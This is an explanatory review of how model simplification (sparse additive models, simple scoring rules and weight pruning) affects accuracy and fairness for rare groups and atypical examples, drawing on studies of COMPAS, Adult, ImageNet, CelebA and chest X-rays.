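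Two results on Adult still hold after this correction. The loss for the "Other" group rose by 0.027, about twice the average. Deleting race did little to this group, so most of the increase must have come from changes in other curves. For the Indian/Eskimo group, deleting race raised the loss by about 0.011, compared with 0.0004 overall. This second result is better evidence that losing one predictor can hurt a small group and barely affect anyone else.

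### A flat curve for race

A sparse GAM can also mislead its readers. On COMPAS, EBM-BF's curve for race was nearly flat, while a GAM with smooth curves and about the same accuracy showed a strong effect of race. Chang and colleagues warn that a sparse model can move the effect of race into correlated predictors such as zip code, where a reader may not recognize it.

Suppose that, in past records, living in district 1 rather than district 2 adds 10 points to a risk score, and belonging to group B rather than the equally large group A adds 5. Eighty per cent of group B and 20% of group A live in district 1. A model that uses only the district finds a difference of 13 points between the districts, because the district picks up part of the group effect. This model captures 91% of the variation that the two predictors explain together, so a sparse method may well leave group membership out. The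 curve for group membership is then flat, yet the model scores group B 7.8 points higher on average. Of those points, 6 come from the real difference between the districts, and the other 1.8 come from the group effect that the district picked up.

The model also overestimates the risk of people from group A in district 1 by 4 points and underestimates the risk of people from group B in district 2 by the same amount. Each of these rarer combinations makes up 10% of the population. A dense model would show the group effect, but Chang and colleagues point out that there is no easy way to judge which GAM is closer to the true causes.

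Sparsity can also flatten part of a single curve. Another method in the comparison, the fused lasso additive model (FLAM), puts an L1 penalty on jumps in the curve between neighbouring values of a predictor. On intensive-care records, EBM's curve showed small dips in predicted mortality near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. FLAM's curve lacked these dips, but FLAM did fit a sharp drop in risk at the average value of a measure of oxygen uptake. That average had been filled in for patients with no measurement, most of whom were healthier. Rarity may explain the difference, since many patients presumably shared the filled-in value and few had blood pressures near 225.

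When Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from known curves, however, FLAM had the best worst-case score for recovering them, at 53.8 out of 100, compared with 38.1 for EBM and 22.8 for EBM-BF. These scores average the error over all records, so they mostly reflect accuracy at common values.

### The premises of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem

These experiments do not show whether simplicity must hurt anyone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove, under several premises, that some more complex score always improves on a simplified one.

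They assume that each applicant has a true value $f(x)$ that depends only on a list of attributes $x$, so group membership makes no difference once the attributes are known. They also assume that every combination of attributes occurs in both groups, and that different sets of applicants never have exactly the same average value by coincidence.

Disadvantage means that the better a combination of attributes is, the more the advantaged group A outnumbers the disadvantaged group D among the people who have it. If $\mu(x,A)$ is the share of the population that belongs to group A and has attributes $x$, the condition is

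$$f(x)>f(x')\;\Rightarrow\;\frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,D)}>\frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',D)}$$

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some attributes and lets the others vary, and the rule scores everyone in a cell at the average of the members' true values. Ignoring a variable creates such cells, and so does a decision tree. At least one cell must combine applicants with different true values, since otherwise the rule simplifies nothing.

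The institution then admits applicants from the highest-scoring cell downward until its places are full. Efficiency is the average true value of those admitted, and equity is the share of them who belong to group D. One rule strictly improves on another if it is at least as good on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for at least one.

### An example with grades and essays

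Take 1,000 college applicants, of whom 200 belong to group D. Their true values depend on two attributes:

| Grades | Essay | True value | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 90 | 320 | 20 |
| High | Weak | 60 | 240 | 40 |
| Low | Strong | 50 | 160 | 40 |
| Low | Weak | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The ratio of A to D falls from 16 in the top row to 0.8 in the bottom row, so the disadvantage condition holds. If the college ignores essays, all 620 applicants with high grades get a score of 76.5, and the other 380 get 35.8. If it then fills its 320 places by lottery among the applicants with high grades, it admits about 31 people from group D. The average true value of the 320 people admitted is 76.5.

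The college can do better by moving the 20 applicants from group D with high grades and strong essays into their own cell, with a score of 90. The other 600 applicants with high grades then score 76.0. The college admits the 20 first and fills the remaining 300 places by lottery among the 600, which adds about 20 more people from group D, for a total of about 40. The average true value rises to 76.9.

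The same change works for any simple rule with a mixed cell that combines applicants of different values. Because the cell leaves the same attributes free for both groups, its best combination of attributes includes some people from group D. Their true value is above the cell's average, so ranking them higher improves both efficiency and equity. The harder case is a rule that already separates the groups. Here, Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the disadvantage condition to show that some applicants from group A must score higher than applicants from group D with identical attributes. Correcting part of that difference improves both efficiency and equity.

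Despite this result, the true score can be worse for group D than the simple one. If the college in the example read every essay and ranked applicants by true value, the average true value would rise to 90, but the college would admit at most 20 people from group D, compared with 31 when it ignores essays. The rule that improves both measures gives a disadvantaged applicant 90 and an advantaged applicant with the same grades and essay 76, so the college would have to treat the groups differently. In some cases, improving on a simple rule also requires scoring identical members of the same group differently, for instance at random. The theorem does not establish how large the improvement is, and in the example efficiency rises by less than half a point.

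### An incentive to use group membership

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem is that, under the same premises, adding group membership to any simplified rule that ignored it raises efficiency and lowers equity. A college that knows both grades and essays has no reason to consider an applicant's group, but a college that ignores essays does. In the example, applicants with high grades have an average true value of 77.1 in group A and 70 in group D, because fewer of those in group D have strong essays. A college interested only in efficiency would therefore fill all 320 places from group A.

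A strict limit on the number of variables can make group membership the best one to keep. In another of their constructed examples, applicants are qualified if they have at least two of three attributes. Suppose each attribute is present, independently, in 90% of group A and 10% of group D, and the groups are equally large. If a college with places for half the applicants can check only one attribute, 91% of those it admits are qualified. If it checks only group membership and admits group A, 97% are qualified. The sparsest accurate rule is then openly discriminatory, whereas the sparse model of COMPAS hid any effect of race. Sparsity can evidently lead to either result, depending on which variable best summarizes the rest.

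### How far the theorem reaches

A real college would have to estimate the true values from past students, and the 20 strongest applicants from group D belong to a rare combination. Suppose students' outcomes vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 40. The college then needs records of at least nine students with this combination for a separate estimate to have a lower expected squared error than the average for all students with high grades. With fewer records, the simpler rule gives the better estimate, for the same reason that dropping a rare predictor from a regression is sometimes right.

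Most sparse GAMs also fall outside the theorem. The true values in the example are additive (20, plus 40 for high grades, plus 30 for a strong essay), so a GAM with both curves would reproduce them exactly. A GAM limited to one curve would become the grades-only rule, which the theorem covers. But a GAM that keeps several curves and drops others generally doesn't give each set of applicants its average value. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave the closely related case of linear approximation as an open question.

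The disadvantaged group need not be small; it is half the population in the paper's two-attribute example. The theorem doesn't cover rare groups that aren't disadvantaged, or some groups that are disadvantaged in a weaker sense. In one constructed case, group D has a slightly lower average value than group A (0.174 against 0.182) but more of the very best applicants, and some simple rules cannot be strictly improved. The theorem also measures equity by places, not by errors, so it doesn't directly predict the losses that Chang and colleagues measured.

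### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, reply that the theorem describes the wrong task. Approximating a function that someone has already chosen will generally cost accuracy, they argue, but fitting a simple model to real, noisy outcomes generally will not. Noise makes complex models overfit, and it leaves many different models with almost the same error. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set contains every model whose objective is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best:

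$$\{f:\ \mathrm{Objective}(f)\le \mathrm{Objective}(f_{\text{best}})+\epsilon\}$$

According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), a large set of this kind may include sparse models and models that satisfy fairness constraints. Rudin and colleagues illustrate the point about sparse models with data on loan defaults. Seven kinds of model, including neural networks and boosted trees, had accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. A single decision tree with seven leaves and a sparse GAM with 11 predictors each reached about 72%. In *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024) found that GAMs with an L0 penalty were much sparser than earlier methods and about as accurate or more accurate. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) extends the claim about sparse models to most tabular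 data with noisy outcomes.

These comparisons concern only average performance. On COMPAS, a tolerance of one percentage point allows about 61 extra errors, nearly twice the number of Asian defendants in the data. Two models in the same Rashomon set can therefore treat a group that small very differently.

Rudin and colleagues see that variety as an advantage. Algorithms can now list all the good models of certain simple kinds, such as the 1,365 best sparse decision trees for COMPAS. A user can then compute any measure of fairness for each model on the list and keep the best one. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports that picking at random among equally accurate models gives a much less fair result than looking for the fairest one.

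### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly supports the claim that good alternatives exist. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Falling Trees* (2026) both cite experiments by Hsu and others on sparse decision trees. Some trees in the Rashomon set did as well on fairness or robustness as models trained directly for those aims. The experiments assessed each property separately, so the fairest tree need not be the most robust. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that regularly finds almost all the good sparse trees, using orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier methods.

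*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) tests most directly whether sparsity narrows the choice. It studies scoring systems, which add up whole-number points and predict "yes" if the total passes a threshold. The researchers used an optimizer, rather than a list of the good models, to find the largest and smallest possible gaps between two groups for a given tolerance and limit on non-zero coefficients, and to prove that no qualifying model lies outside that range. At the loosest tolerance, a model's error could be up to a fifth of the way from the best possible error to the error from always predicting the more common class.

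The range was wide, but limiting the number of coefficients narrowed it until no qualifying system was even-handed by these measures of fairness. On Adult, with fewer than 20 coefficients, every qualifying system predicted high incomes for a larger share of men than of women. On COMPAS, with five coefficients, every system predicted reoffending more often for African-Americans than for other defendants, by at least 18.7 percentage points on average.

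The results were milder when Langlade and colleagues compared recall. On Adult, even the sparse systems included some with higher recall for women than for men. Recall is more relevant to missed cases, because a gap in prediction rates can simply reflect a gap in the data. On a third dataset, of credit-card defaults, the researchers call discrimination against women "certifiably inevitable" with nine coefficients and a moderate tolerance. But the most favourable gap for women averaged only −0.009, with a standard deviation of 0.108 across five training samples, so the conclusion probably doesn't hold for every sample.

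The kind of simplicity also mattered. Langlade and colleagues repeated the analysis with decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees whose branches can rejoin. On the credit data, there were always some diagrams that favoured women and others that favoured men, even with only four decision points. But each decision point combines several predictors, so these diagrams are harder to read than a scoring system.

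This evidence does not settle the question for small groups. Langlade and colleagues compared men with women, and African-Americans with everyone else, using training samples of 500. A sample of that size from the Adult dataset would contain about four people from the "Other" group.

Choosing a model by looping over a list also becomes unreliable when the group is tiny. Suppose all 1,365 trees for COMPAS were truly 70% accurate on Asian defendants and made their errors independently. If each tree were tested on all 31 of those defendants, the top scorer would probably get 29 right (94%) by luck alone. Real trees in the set make many of the same errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

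Hsu and colleagues also suggest using the Rashomon set after deployment. If monitoring or an audit reveals that a model fails on certain inputs, its operator can switch to another model in the set that has nearly the same accuracy but handles those inputs better, without retraining. This could help with rare failures that nobody anticipated, but only after someone has noticed them.

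## Pruned ImageNet classifiers and atypical images

A sparse additive model has few enough curves for a reader to check each one, but an image classifier has millions of weights. Pruning is the most direct way to reduce that number. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet and examined more than the average score. They concluded that compression disproportionately harms the underrepresented long tail of the data, but their ImageNet results support a narrower claim.

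### Removing the smallest weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero by setting them to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. Hooker and colleagues did this during training. At regular intervals, the algorithm removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, and training then continues so that the other weights can compensate. This repeats until the share of zeros reaches a target. A common schedule removes most weights early, so a network with a 90% target reaches 79% halfway through the pruning period. According to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a paper on pruned intrusion detectors, experiments of this kind let removed weights recover later in training, and the standard software does not prune the network's first layer.

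A weight can be small because it is rarely useful. Imagine two weights that would both ideally equal 1, one needed on half of all images and the other on one image in a thousand. Networks usually train with weight decay, which pulls both toward zero. If each weight $w$ minimizes $p(1-w)^2+\lambda w^2$, where $p$ is the share of images that need it, it settles at

$$w=\frac{p}{p+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.001, the common weight settles at 0.998 and the rare one at 0.5. Magnitude pruning removes the rare weight first, even though it matters just as much for the images that use it. Weights in a real network interact, so this is only a rough guide to what pruning removes.

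### Which classes changed

Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, which let them separate the effect of pruning from variation between training runs. For each class, they tested whether recall changed more or less than overall accuracy.

| Weights removed | Top-1 accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 of 1,000 |
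| 70% | 75.02% | 372 of 1,000 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 of 1,000 |

At 50% pruning, overall top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the network's first choice is the correct label) falls by 0.81 percentage points. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would flag about 50 classes, so most of the 170 flagged classes probably reflect real effects.

Each class's change in recall is measured relative to the change in overall accuracy. At 90% pruning, overall accuracy fell by 4.08 points, so a class whose recall fell by 4 points would count as roughly unaffected, and one whose recall stayed the same would count as a gain. Some classes gained in this relative sense, but the average loss was larger than the average gain. Because every class has 50 test images, the relative gains and losses must cancel out across all classes. The larger average loss therefore suggests that the losses were concentrated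 in fewer classes than the gains.

A statistically significant change can still be small. If a class's recall varies by 2 points from one training run to the next, comparing two sets of 30 networks can detect a difference of about 1 point, or half an image out of 50. The test also treats those 50 images as fixed, so a significant result is good evidence that pruning changed how networks handle them, but weaker evidence about other images of the same class.

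Hooker and colleagues also tested quantization, which stores each weight less precisely but removes none. With 8-bit fixed-point weights, 119 classes changed significantly, fewer than at any pruning level in the table. Going from the usual 32 bits per weight to 8 saves about as much space as removing three quarters of the weights, so compression alone seems less disruptive than removing connections. Only removing connections has much to do with interpretability, since a quantized network has as many connections to read as before.

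### Pruning identified exemplars

To find the individual images behind these changes, Hooker and colleagues took the most common prediction among the unpruned networks for each test image and compared it with the most common prediction among the pruned ones. If the two differ, the image is a "pruning identified exemplar". People then looked at a sample of these images and a sample of others:

| | Exemplars | Other images |
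|---|---|---|
| Unclear or wrong label | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Fine-grained category | 43.55% | 8.9% |

A network can correctly identify what is in the first two kinds of image and still be marked wrong. If a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, ImageNet accepts only one label, so a pruned network that switches from one object to the other hasn't necessarily become worse at recognizing objects. Because the categories overlap, the percentages only set limits on how many images had a clear, correct label and a single object. The share was between 21% and 41% for the exemplars and between 52% and 60% for the other images. With fine-grained categories, confusing two breeds of terrier is a real mistake, and pruning may well have removed the network's ability to tell them apart.

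The definition also makes difficult images more likely to count as exemplars. Suppose 60% of all unpruned networks would give an image one label and 40% another. Two randomly chosen sets of 30 unpruned networks would then have different majority labels about 24% of the time. An image that every network labels the same way would never become an exemplar by chance. Comparing two sets of unpruned networks would show how many exemplars arise by chance.

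ImageNet's classes are roughly balanced, so differences in class frequency can't explain much of why pruning hurt some classes more than others. The exemplars are atypical or hard to label. Some are presumably rare kinds of image within a common class, but others have no clear right answer, so a changed prediction matters little for them. Evidence about rare classes has to come from data that contain them. In medical imaging, where some diseases are much rarer than others, *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports that classes lose more under pruning the rarer they are.

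### Why rare kinds require memorization

Feldman's theory of rare kinds could explain why pruning would hurt atypical images even when the classes are balanced, because a class of any size can contain many rare kinds. The theory defines memorization of a training example $(x_i, y_i)$ as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=P(\text{correct on }x_i\mid\text{trained with it})-P(\text{correct on }x_i\mid\text{trained without it})$$

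A typical photograph of a sunflower has a value near zero, because the network can learn to label it from the other sunflowers. A value near 1 means the network gets the image right only because it trained on that image and its label.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner is trained on 10,000 images from ten classes. Besides the common kinds of image, the population they are drawn from includes 1,000 uncommon kinds, each making up one image in 10,000, and 100,000 freak kinds, each making up one in a million. On average, 368 of the uncommon kinds and 990 of the freak kinds will appear exactly once in the training set, and the learner can't distinguish the two groups.

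If the learner memorizes all 1,358 labels, it can apply each one to the rest of its kind. Those kinds make up 3.8% of future images. Guessing among ten classes would get a tenth of them right anyway, so memorization raises accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. About 97% of that gain comes from the 368 uncommon kinds. Memorizing the other 990 labels barely raises accuracy, but the learner can't skip them without risking skipping useful ones too.

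Feldman's theorem puts this in general terms:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{best possible error}+\tau_1\times(\text{single examples the learner gets wrong})$$

$\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that appears once in the training data. In the small case, it is about 0.28 divided by the number of training images. If the data had only common and extremely rare kinds, with none in between, $\tau_1$ would be close to zero and memorization would be pointless.

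Pruning is relevant here because memorizing takes capacity. A network usually has to become more complex to fit a label that the rest of the data doesn't predict, and Feldman names regularization and compression as ways of limiting that complexity. One calculation caps memorization of any example at 0.5 on the scale above. With ten classes, 5,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, the cap lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. With 10,000 examples it lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, so a group with less data can lose more than twice as much from the same cap.

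The calculation that fits ImageNet best keeps the number of examples at 50,000 and raises the number of kinds to 25,000, which gives a drop of 3.1 points. Two classes of equal size could therefore have very different drops if one contains many more kinds than the other, the sort of pattern Hooker and colleagues found. Checking this by counting kinds would be difficult, because Feldman's kinds depend on how the network represents images and may not match any category a person would recognize.

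The theory doesn't explain all of the exemplars. They are test images, so no network has memorized them. A network's prediction for an atypical test image may depend on a memorized training image that resembles it, but its prediction for a test image with a wrong or disputed label probably changes with pruning just because two classes scored almost equally.

### Memorized images in ImageNet

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for memorized images in real data. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet, because removing one image at a time and retraining would have taken millions of runs. To estimate each image's memorization value, they compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not. About 32% of the training images had a value of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared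 with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. On inspection, the memorized images were a mixture of atypical pictures and outliers or labelling mistakes, as the theory predicts.

They also searched for pairs in which one memorized training image noticeably affected accuracy on one test image. They found such pairs for 1,462 test images, 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training image. The two images in a pair usually look alike. This is the most direct evidence that single examples matter, but even if pruned networks got all 1,462 test images wrong, accuracy would fall by less than the 4.08 points lost at 90% pruning. The rest would have to come from weaker dependencies or from something other than memorization.

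They also found that retraining only the last layer on random samples of CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, failed completely to detect the memorized examples. Most of the memorization evidently happens in the deeper layers, which hold most of the weights, so pruning the whole network can affect it.

Dam, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of the Long Tail on Neural Network Compression*, connected the two lines of work. They asked whether the disagreements between a full network and its compressed version correlate with memorized training data, and found evidence that they do for several architectures and methods of compression. This supports Feldman's explanation, though a correlation could also arise if some images are hard both to learn and to compress. (Memorization in this sense differs from what Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of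 Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, studied. They counted how often a network gets a training image right and later gets it wrong during ordinary training, with no pruning.)

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, says it is unclear how well the theory applies beyond long-tailed data to more typical datasets. It also notes that memorizing labels can do harm when many of them are wrong.

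### When pruning helps

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the learning rate and trained it again, repeating this until few weights were left. They scored every training image by how far the network's predictions early in training were from the correct label. High-scoring images tend to most influence what the network learns, and they include both unusual and mislabelled images.

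At the pruning level with the best test accuracy, the pruned networks fitted the training images at least as well as the unpruned ones, and the fit improved most on high-scoring images. The extra training was responsible, since networks on the standard datasets did at least as well when Jin and colleagues repeated the same cycles without removing any weights.

Heavier pruning worked differently, by making the network fit wrong labels less closely. One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random labels on between 15% and 60% of the training images. An unpruned network fitted the wrong labels almost as well as the right ones, with a difference in loss of only 0.03 to 0.13. In the pruned network with the best test accuracy, the difference was 1.38 to 2.97. Fitting the wrong labels less closely improved test accuracy by 5.2% when 15% of the labels were random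 and by 34.6% when 60% were.

That is a benefit, but in Feldman's terms it has the same source as the harm. A network that can no longer memorize a mislabelled picture probably can't memorize a correctly labelled but unusual one either. Jin and colleagues found that the average loss on the original images stayed low, but a low average could easily hide high loss on a few atypical images. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many of the single examples are mistakes.

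One of Jin and colleagues' two conclusions about fairness is that pruning harms particular subsets of examples only when it removes a relatively large share of the weights. This seems to conflict with Hooker and colleagues' finding that 170 classes changed at 50% pruning, but the studies measured different things. Jin and colleagues measured loss on training images, while Hooker and colleagues measured recall on test images relative to the average, so a class that improved less than the rest could count as harmed. Jin and colleagues' networks also got much more training. Both results are probably right, and pruning moderately and retraining for long enough probably reduces the risk to particular subsets.

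They also conclude that the harm in these experiments comes from having fewer weights, whatever the method. Narrower networks that had never been pruned showed a similar pattern across subsets of images. If they are right, an engineer who trains a small network from the start should expect much the same harm.

*Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (2022) adds a prediction about which classes will lose when the data are balanced. It measures each class by

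$$\frac{\text{recall}-\text{accuracy}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

If overall accuracy is 75%, a class with 60% recall scores −0.2. Heavy pruning lowered negative scores and raised positive ones, and the effect was larger on difficult tasks. Removing weights at random did not have this effect, so a general fall in accuracy can't fully explain it. Moderate pruning sometimes both raised accuracy and narrowed the differences between classes.

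The pruning procedure can matter as much as the amount of pruning. *Input-Layer Starvation* examined small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices from tables of measurements. Most of the damage to individual classes was avoidable and came from pruning layer by layer, which also thinned the networks' small input layer. The smaller remainder seemed intrinsic to losing capacity. This doesn't undercut the ImageNet results, where the first layer is large and pruning normally spares it, but it suggests that not every loss in a pruned model should be blamed on sparsity.

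### Pruning and memorized data in 2025 and 2026

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that store memorized examples. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels, which the networks could fit only by memorizing them. They then split the weight matrices into components and ordered these by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when a component changes.

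Curvature is high for a single memorized image in the components it depends on, but different images depend on different components, so these components look flat when averaged over the whole dataset. Likewise, in the earlier example with two invented weights, the rare weight matters as much as the common one on the images that depend on it, but its average curvature is 500 times lower. Any method that keeps what matters most on average will therefore tend to discard the rare weight.

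In the network's last layer, the 10% of components with the highest average curvature responded more than twice as strongly to ordinary images as to memorized ones. Stronger weight decay usually sharpened this separation, so at least one common regularizer affects where a network stores memorized images. Removing the low-curvature components suppressed the memorized labels while overall performance stayed strong.

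Removing memorized random labels is desirable, but it can also remove useful knowledge stored in the same place. When Merullo and colleagues made the same kind of edit to a language model, the model got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, though it could still reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. Removing memorized examples may also make a model worse at handling new combinations of rare features, since the theory in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) implies that memorizing rare examples can help with this.

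Privacy researchers want models to forget their training data, so they see the same effect as a benefit. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) reports that pruning makes language models reproduce less of their training text but also lose some general ability. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removes attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words, but keeps those that matter for a chosen benchmark. This sharply reduced word-for-word recitation while the benchmark score stayed steady. In one test on GPT-2-XL, removing heads at random left fewer memorized passages than the selective method (330 against 473), but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10 to 147. We can't tell from a steady benchmark score whether the selective method also removed rare knowledge that someone will need.

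Pruning may also hide memorized material without erasing it. *Finding DoRI* (2025) studied image generators after two pruning-based methods had stopped them from reproducing particular training images. The original prompts no longer produced those images, but 50 steps of optimizing the input recovered them almost pixel for pixel. The same procedure didn't reproduce images that the generator had never memorized. If classifiers behave similarly, a pruned network that fails on a rare kind of image might still contain much of what it needs to recognize that kind.

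## Pruned face and chest X-ray classifiers

ImageNet's classes are too similar in size to show what pruning does to rare groups, but CelebA's photographs are labelled by sex, age and hair colour, and some combinations are scarce. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a standard network, ResNet-18, to classify the person in each photograph as blond or not. Blond people labelled "male" make up 0.85% of the training images, and those labelled "not male" make up 14%. As in the ImageNet experiments, the researchers gradually removed the smallest weights during training.

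Accuracy barely changed, from 94.73% without pruning to 94.81% with half the weights removed and 93.39% with 95% removed. The table compares error rates for the unpruned and the 95% pruned networks, each averaged over ten networks.

| | Unpruned | 95% pruned | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Other non-blond people called blond | 4.12% | 4.39% | 0.27 | 6% |
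| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 67.92% | 5.27 | 8% |
| Other blond people missed | 19.09% | 26.78% | 7.69 | 40% |
| All errors, men | 2.37% | 2.95% | 0.58 | 24% |
| All errors, everyone else | 7.15% | 8.92% | 1.77 | 25% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the first row, where false positives rose by half for men and by only 6% for everyone else. They link this to the scarcity of blond men in the training data. But the men in that row are not blond, and the error rates imply that they are about 98% of the men in the test images. Blond men appear in the third row, where pruning raised the miss rate less for them than for other blond people, in both points and per cent. However, the proportional drop in the number of people found was larger for blond men. The networks found 37% of them before pruning and 32% after, a net loss of about one in seven, compared with about one in ten for other blond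 people.

The figures are better evidence about blond people, the rare class, than about blond men, the rare group within it. Across both sexes, the share of blond people the networks missed rose from 22.0% to 29.6% after pruning, while the share of non-blond people they called blond rose only from 2.7% to 3.1%. Whether recall fell more for blond men than for other blond people depends on how the drop is calculated, partly because the unpruned networks already missed most blond men, so their recall had little room to fall.

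The results for age are more consistent. People not labelled "young" are roughly a quarter of the test images, and pruning hurt them more by every measure. Their total error rose from 5.73% to 7.78%, while that of young people rose from 5.17% to 6.23%. Age also accounts for most of the effect in the first row of the table. False positives hardly changed for young men (0.81% to 0.86%) but doubled for older men (1.12% to 2.25%), perhaps because heavily pruned networks are worse at telling grey hair from blond. Older men without blond hair are about 15% of the images, so the largest relative increase in the study was in a group that is not very rare.

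### A different way of pruning the same classifier

*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) used the same architecture and photographs but reached a milder conclusion. The networks could lose 90% to 95% of their weights without becoming less accurate or substantially more biased. Bias grew noticeably only when between 95% and 99.5% of the weights were removed.

Hooker and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer. Iofinova and colleagues applied a single cut-off to the whole network, so layers with larger weights kept more of them. They also trained for longer, with 100 passes through the data for networks that predict all 40 CelebA attributes at once. Networks for a single attribute got 20 passes, slightly more than the roughly 16 in the earlier study, but they also did about as well as their unpruned counterparts. For those networks, the pruning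 rule is probably the more important difference. The rule also mattered for the intrusion detectors in *Input-Layer Starvation*, where removing 80% of the weights layer by layer seriously damaged 17 of 34 classes, while removing the same share with a single cut-off damaged none.

The two CelebA studies also define bias differently. Iofinova and colleagues mainly use bias amplification, which compares the make-up of the people to whom a network gives a label with the make-up of those who really have it:

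$$\mathrm{BA}=P(\text{group}\mid\text{predicted label})-P(\text{group}\mid\text{true label})$$

Bias amplification is calculated for the group that tends to have the label in the training data. If 70% of people with earrings are women, but women make up 75% of the people the network labels as wearing earrings, bias amplification is 0.05.

This measure can miss a loss of recall. Hooker and colleagues report enough error rates to calculate it for their networks. About 93.2% of the blond people in the test images are not male, compared with 94.6% of the people the unpruned networks called blond and 93.2% of those the pruned networks called blond. By this measure, removing 95% of the weights eliminated the bias, although the pruned networks found fewer blond men. The proportions matched because the pruned networks also called more non-blond men blond. *Input-Layer Starvation* contains a more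 extreme case. After layer-by-layer pruning, the share of attacks that the detector mistook for harmless traffic fell from 4.35% to 0.88%, but the share of harmless traffic it flagged as an attack rose from 32% to 82%.

Iofinova and colleagues also measured how often networks predicted an attribute's rarer value, which is more relevant to rare cases. Most CelebA attributes have a common value and a rarer one, split about 80 to 20 on average. Unpruned networks trained on all 40 attributes predicted the rarer value 90% as often as it occurred, on average. Networks with 99.5% of their weights removed predicted it only 81% as often as it occurred. Average accuracy did not reflect this decline, and was slightly higher in the pruned networks (91.1%, compared with 90.4%).

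Pruning had little effect on bias amplification in networks trained on a single attribute, including blond hair, but bias in these networks was already high before pruning. For the attribute "oval face", bias amplification with respect to sex was about 0.15 in an unpruned network trained on that attribute alone and 0.04 in one trained on all 40. Learning many attributes probably gave the second network a richer set of features, and heavy pruning then removed that advantage.

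Iofinova and colleagues also tested two remedies that require no group labels. The first moved each attribute's cut-off until the network predicted the attribute as often as it occurred in held-out data. This nearly eliminated bias amplification in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed. The second corrected by hand the predictions the unpruned network was least certain about. At 99.5% pruning, correcting 5% of predictions lowered average bias amplification by 23%, and correcting 10% lowered it by 35%.

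### Rare diseases in chest X-rays

CelebA has one rare combination of interest, but medical image datasets can have several rare classes. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used two collections of chest X-rays, one with 112,120 images and 20 classes and the other with 257,018 images and 19 classes. They added five rare findings from radiologists' reports, so the classes ranged from under 100 training images to over 70,000. Each X-ray can show several diseases at once.

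For each collection, they trained 30 ResNet-50 networks, then set the smallest 5% to 95% of each network's weights to zero. As described, the procedure includes no retraining after pruning, which makes it harsher than the gradual pruning used on CelebA. They scored each disease by average precision, which summarizes, over all cut-offs, what share of the X-rays flagged for a disease show it.

The mean score over all diseases first fell significantly at 65% pruning in the smaller collection and at 60% in the larger one. This mean weights rare and common diseases equally, so poor performance on rare diseases lowers it more than it lowers overall accuracy. Beyond those pruning levels, scores fell steeply, generally for rare diseases first. Holste and colleagues noted the pruning level at which each disease had lost a fifth of its original score. The rank correlation between this level and the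 disease's frequency was 0.61 in the smaller collection and 0.93 in the larger one, where 1 would mean that diseases reached this loss in exact order of rarity. At 95% pruning, the correlation between frequency and the proportion of the score retained was 0.75 in both collections.

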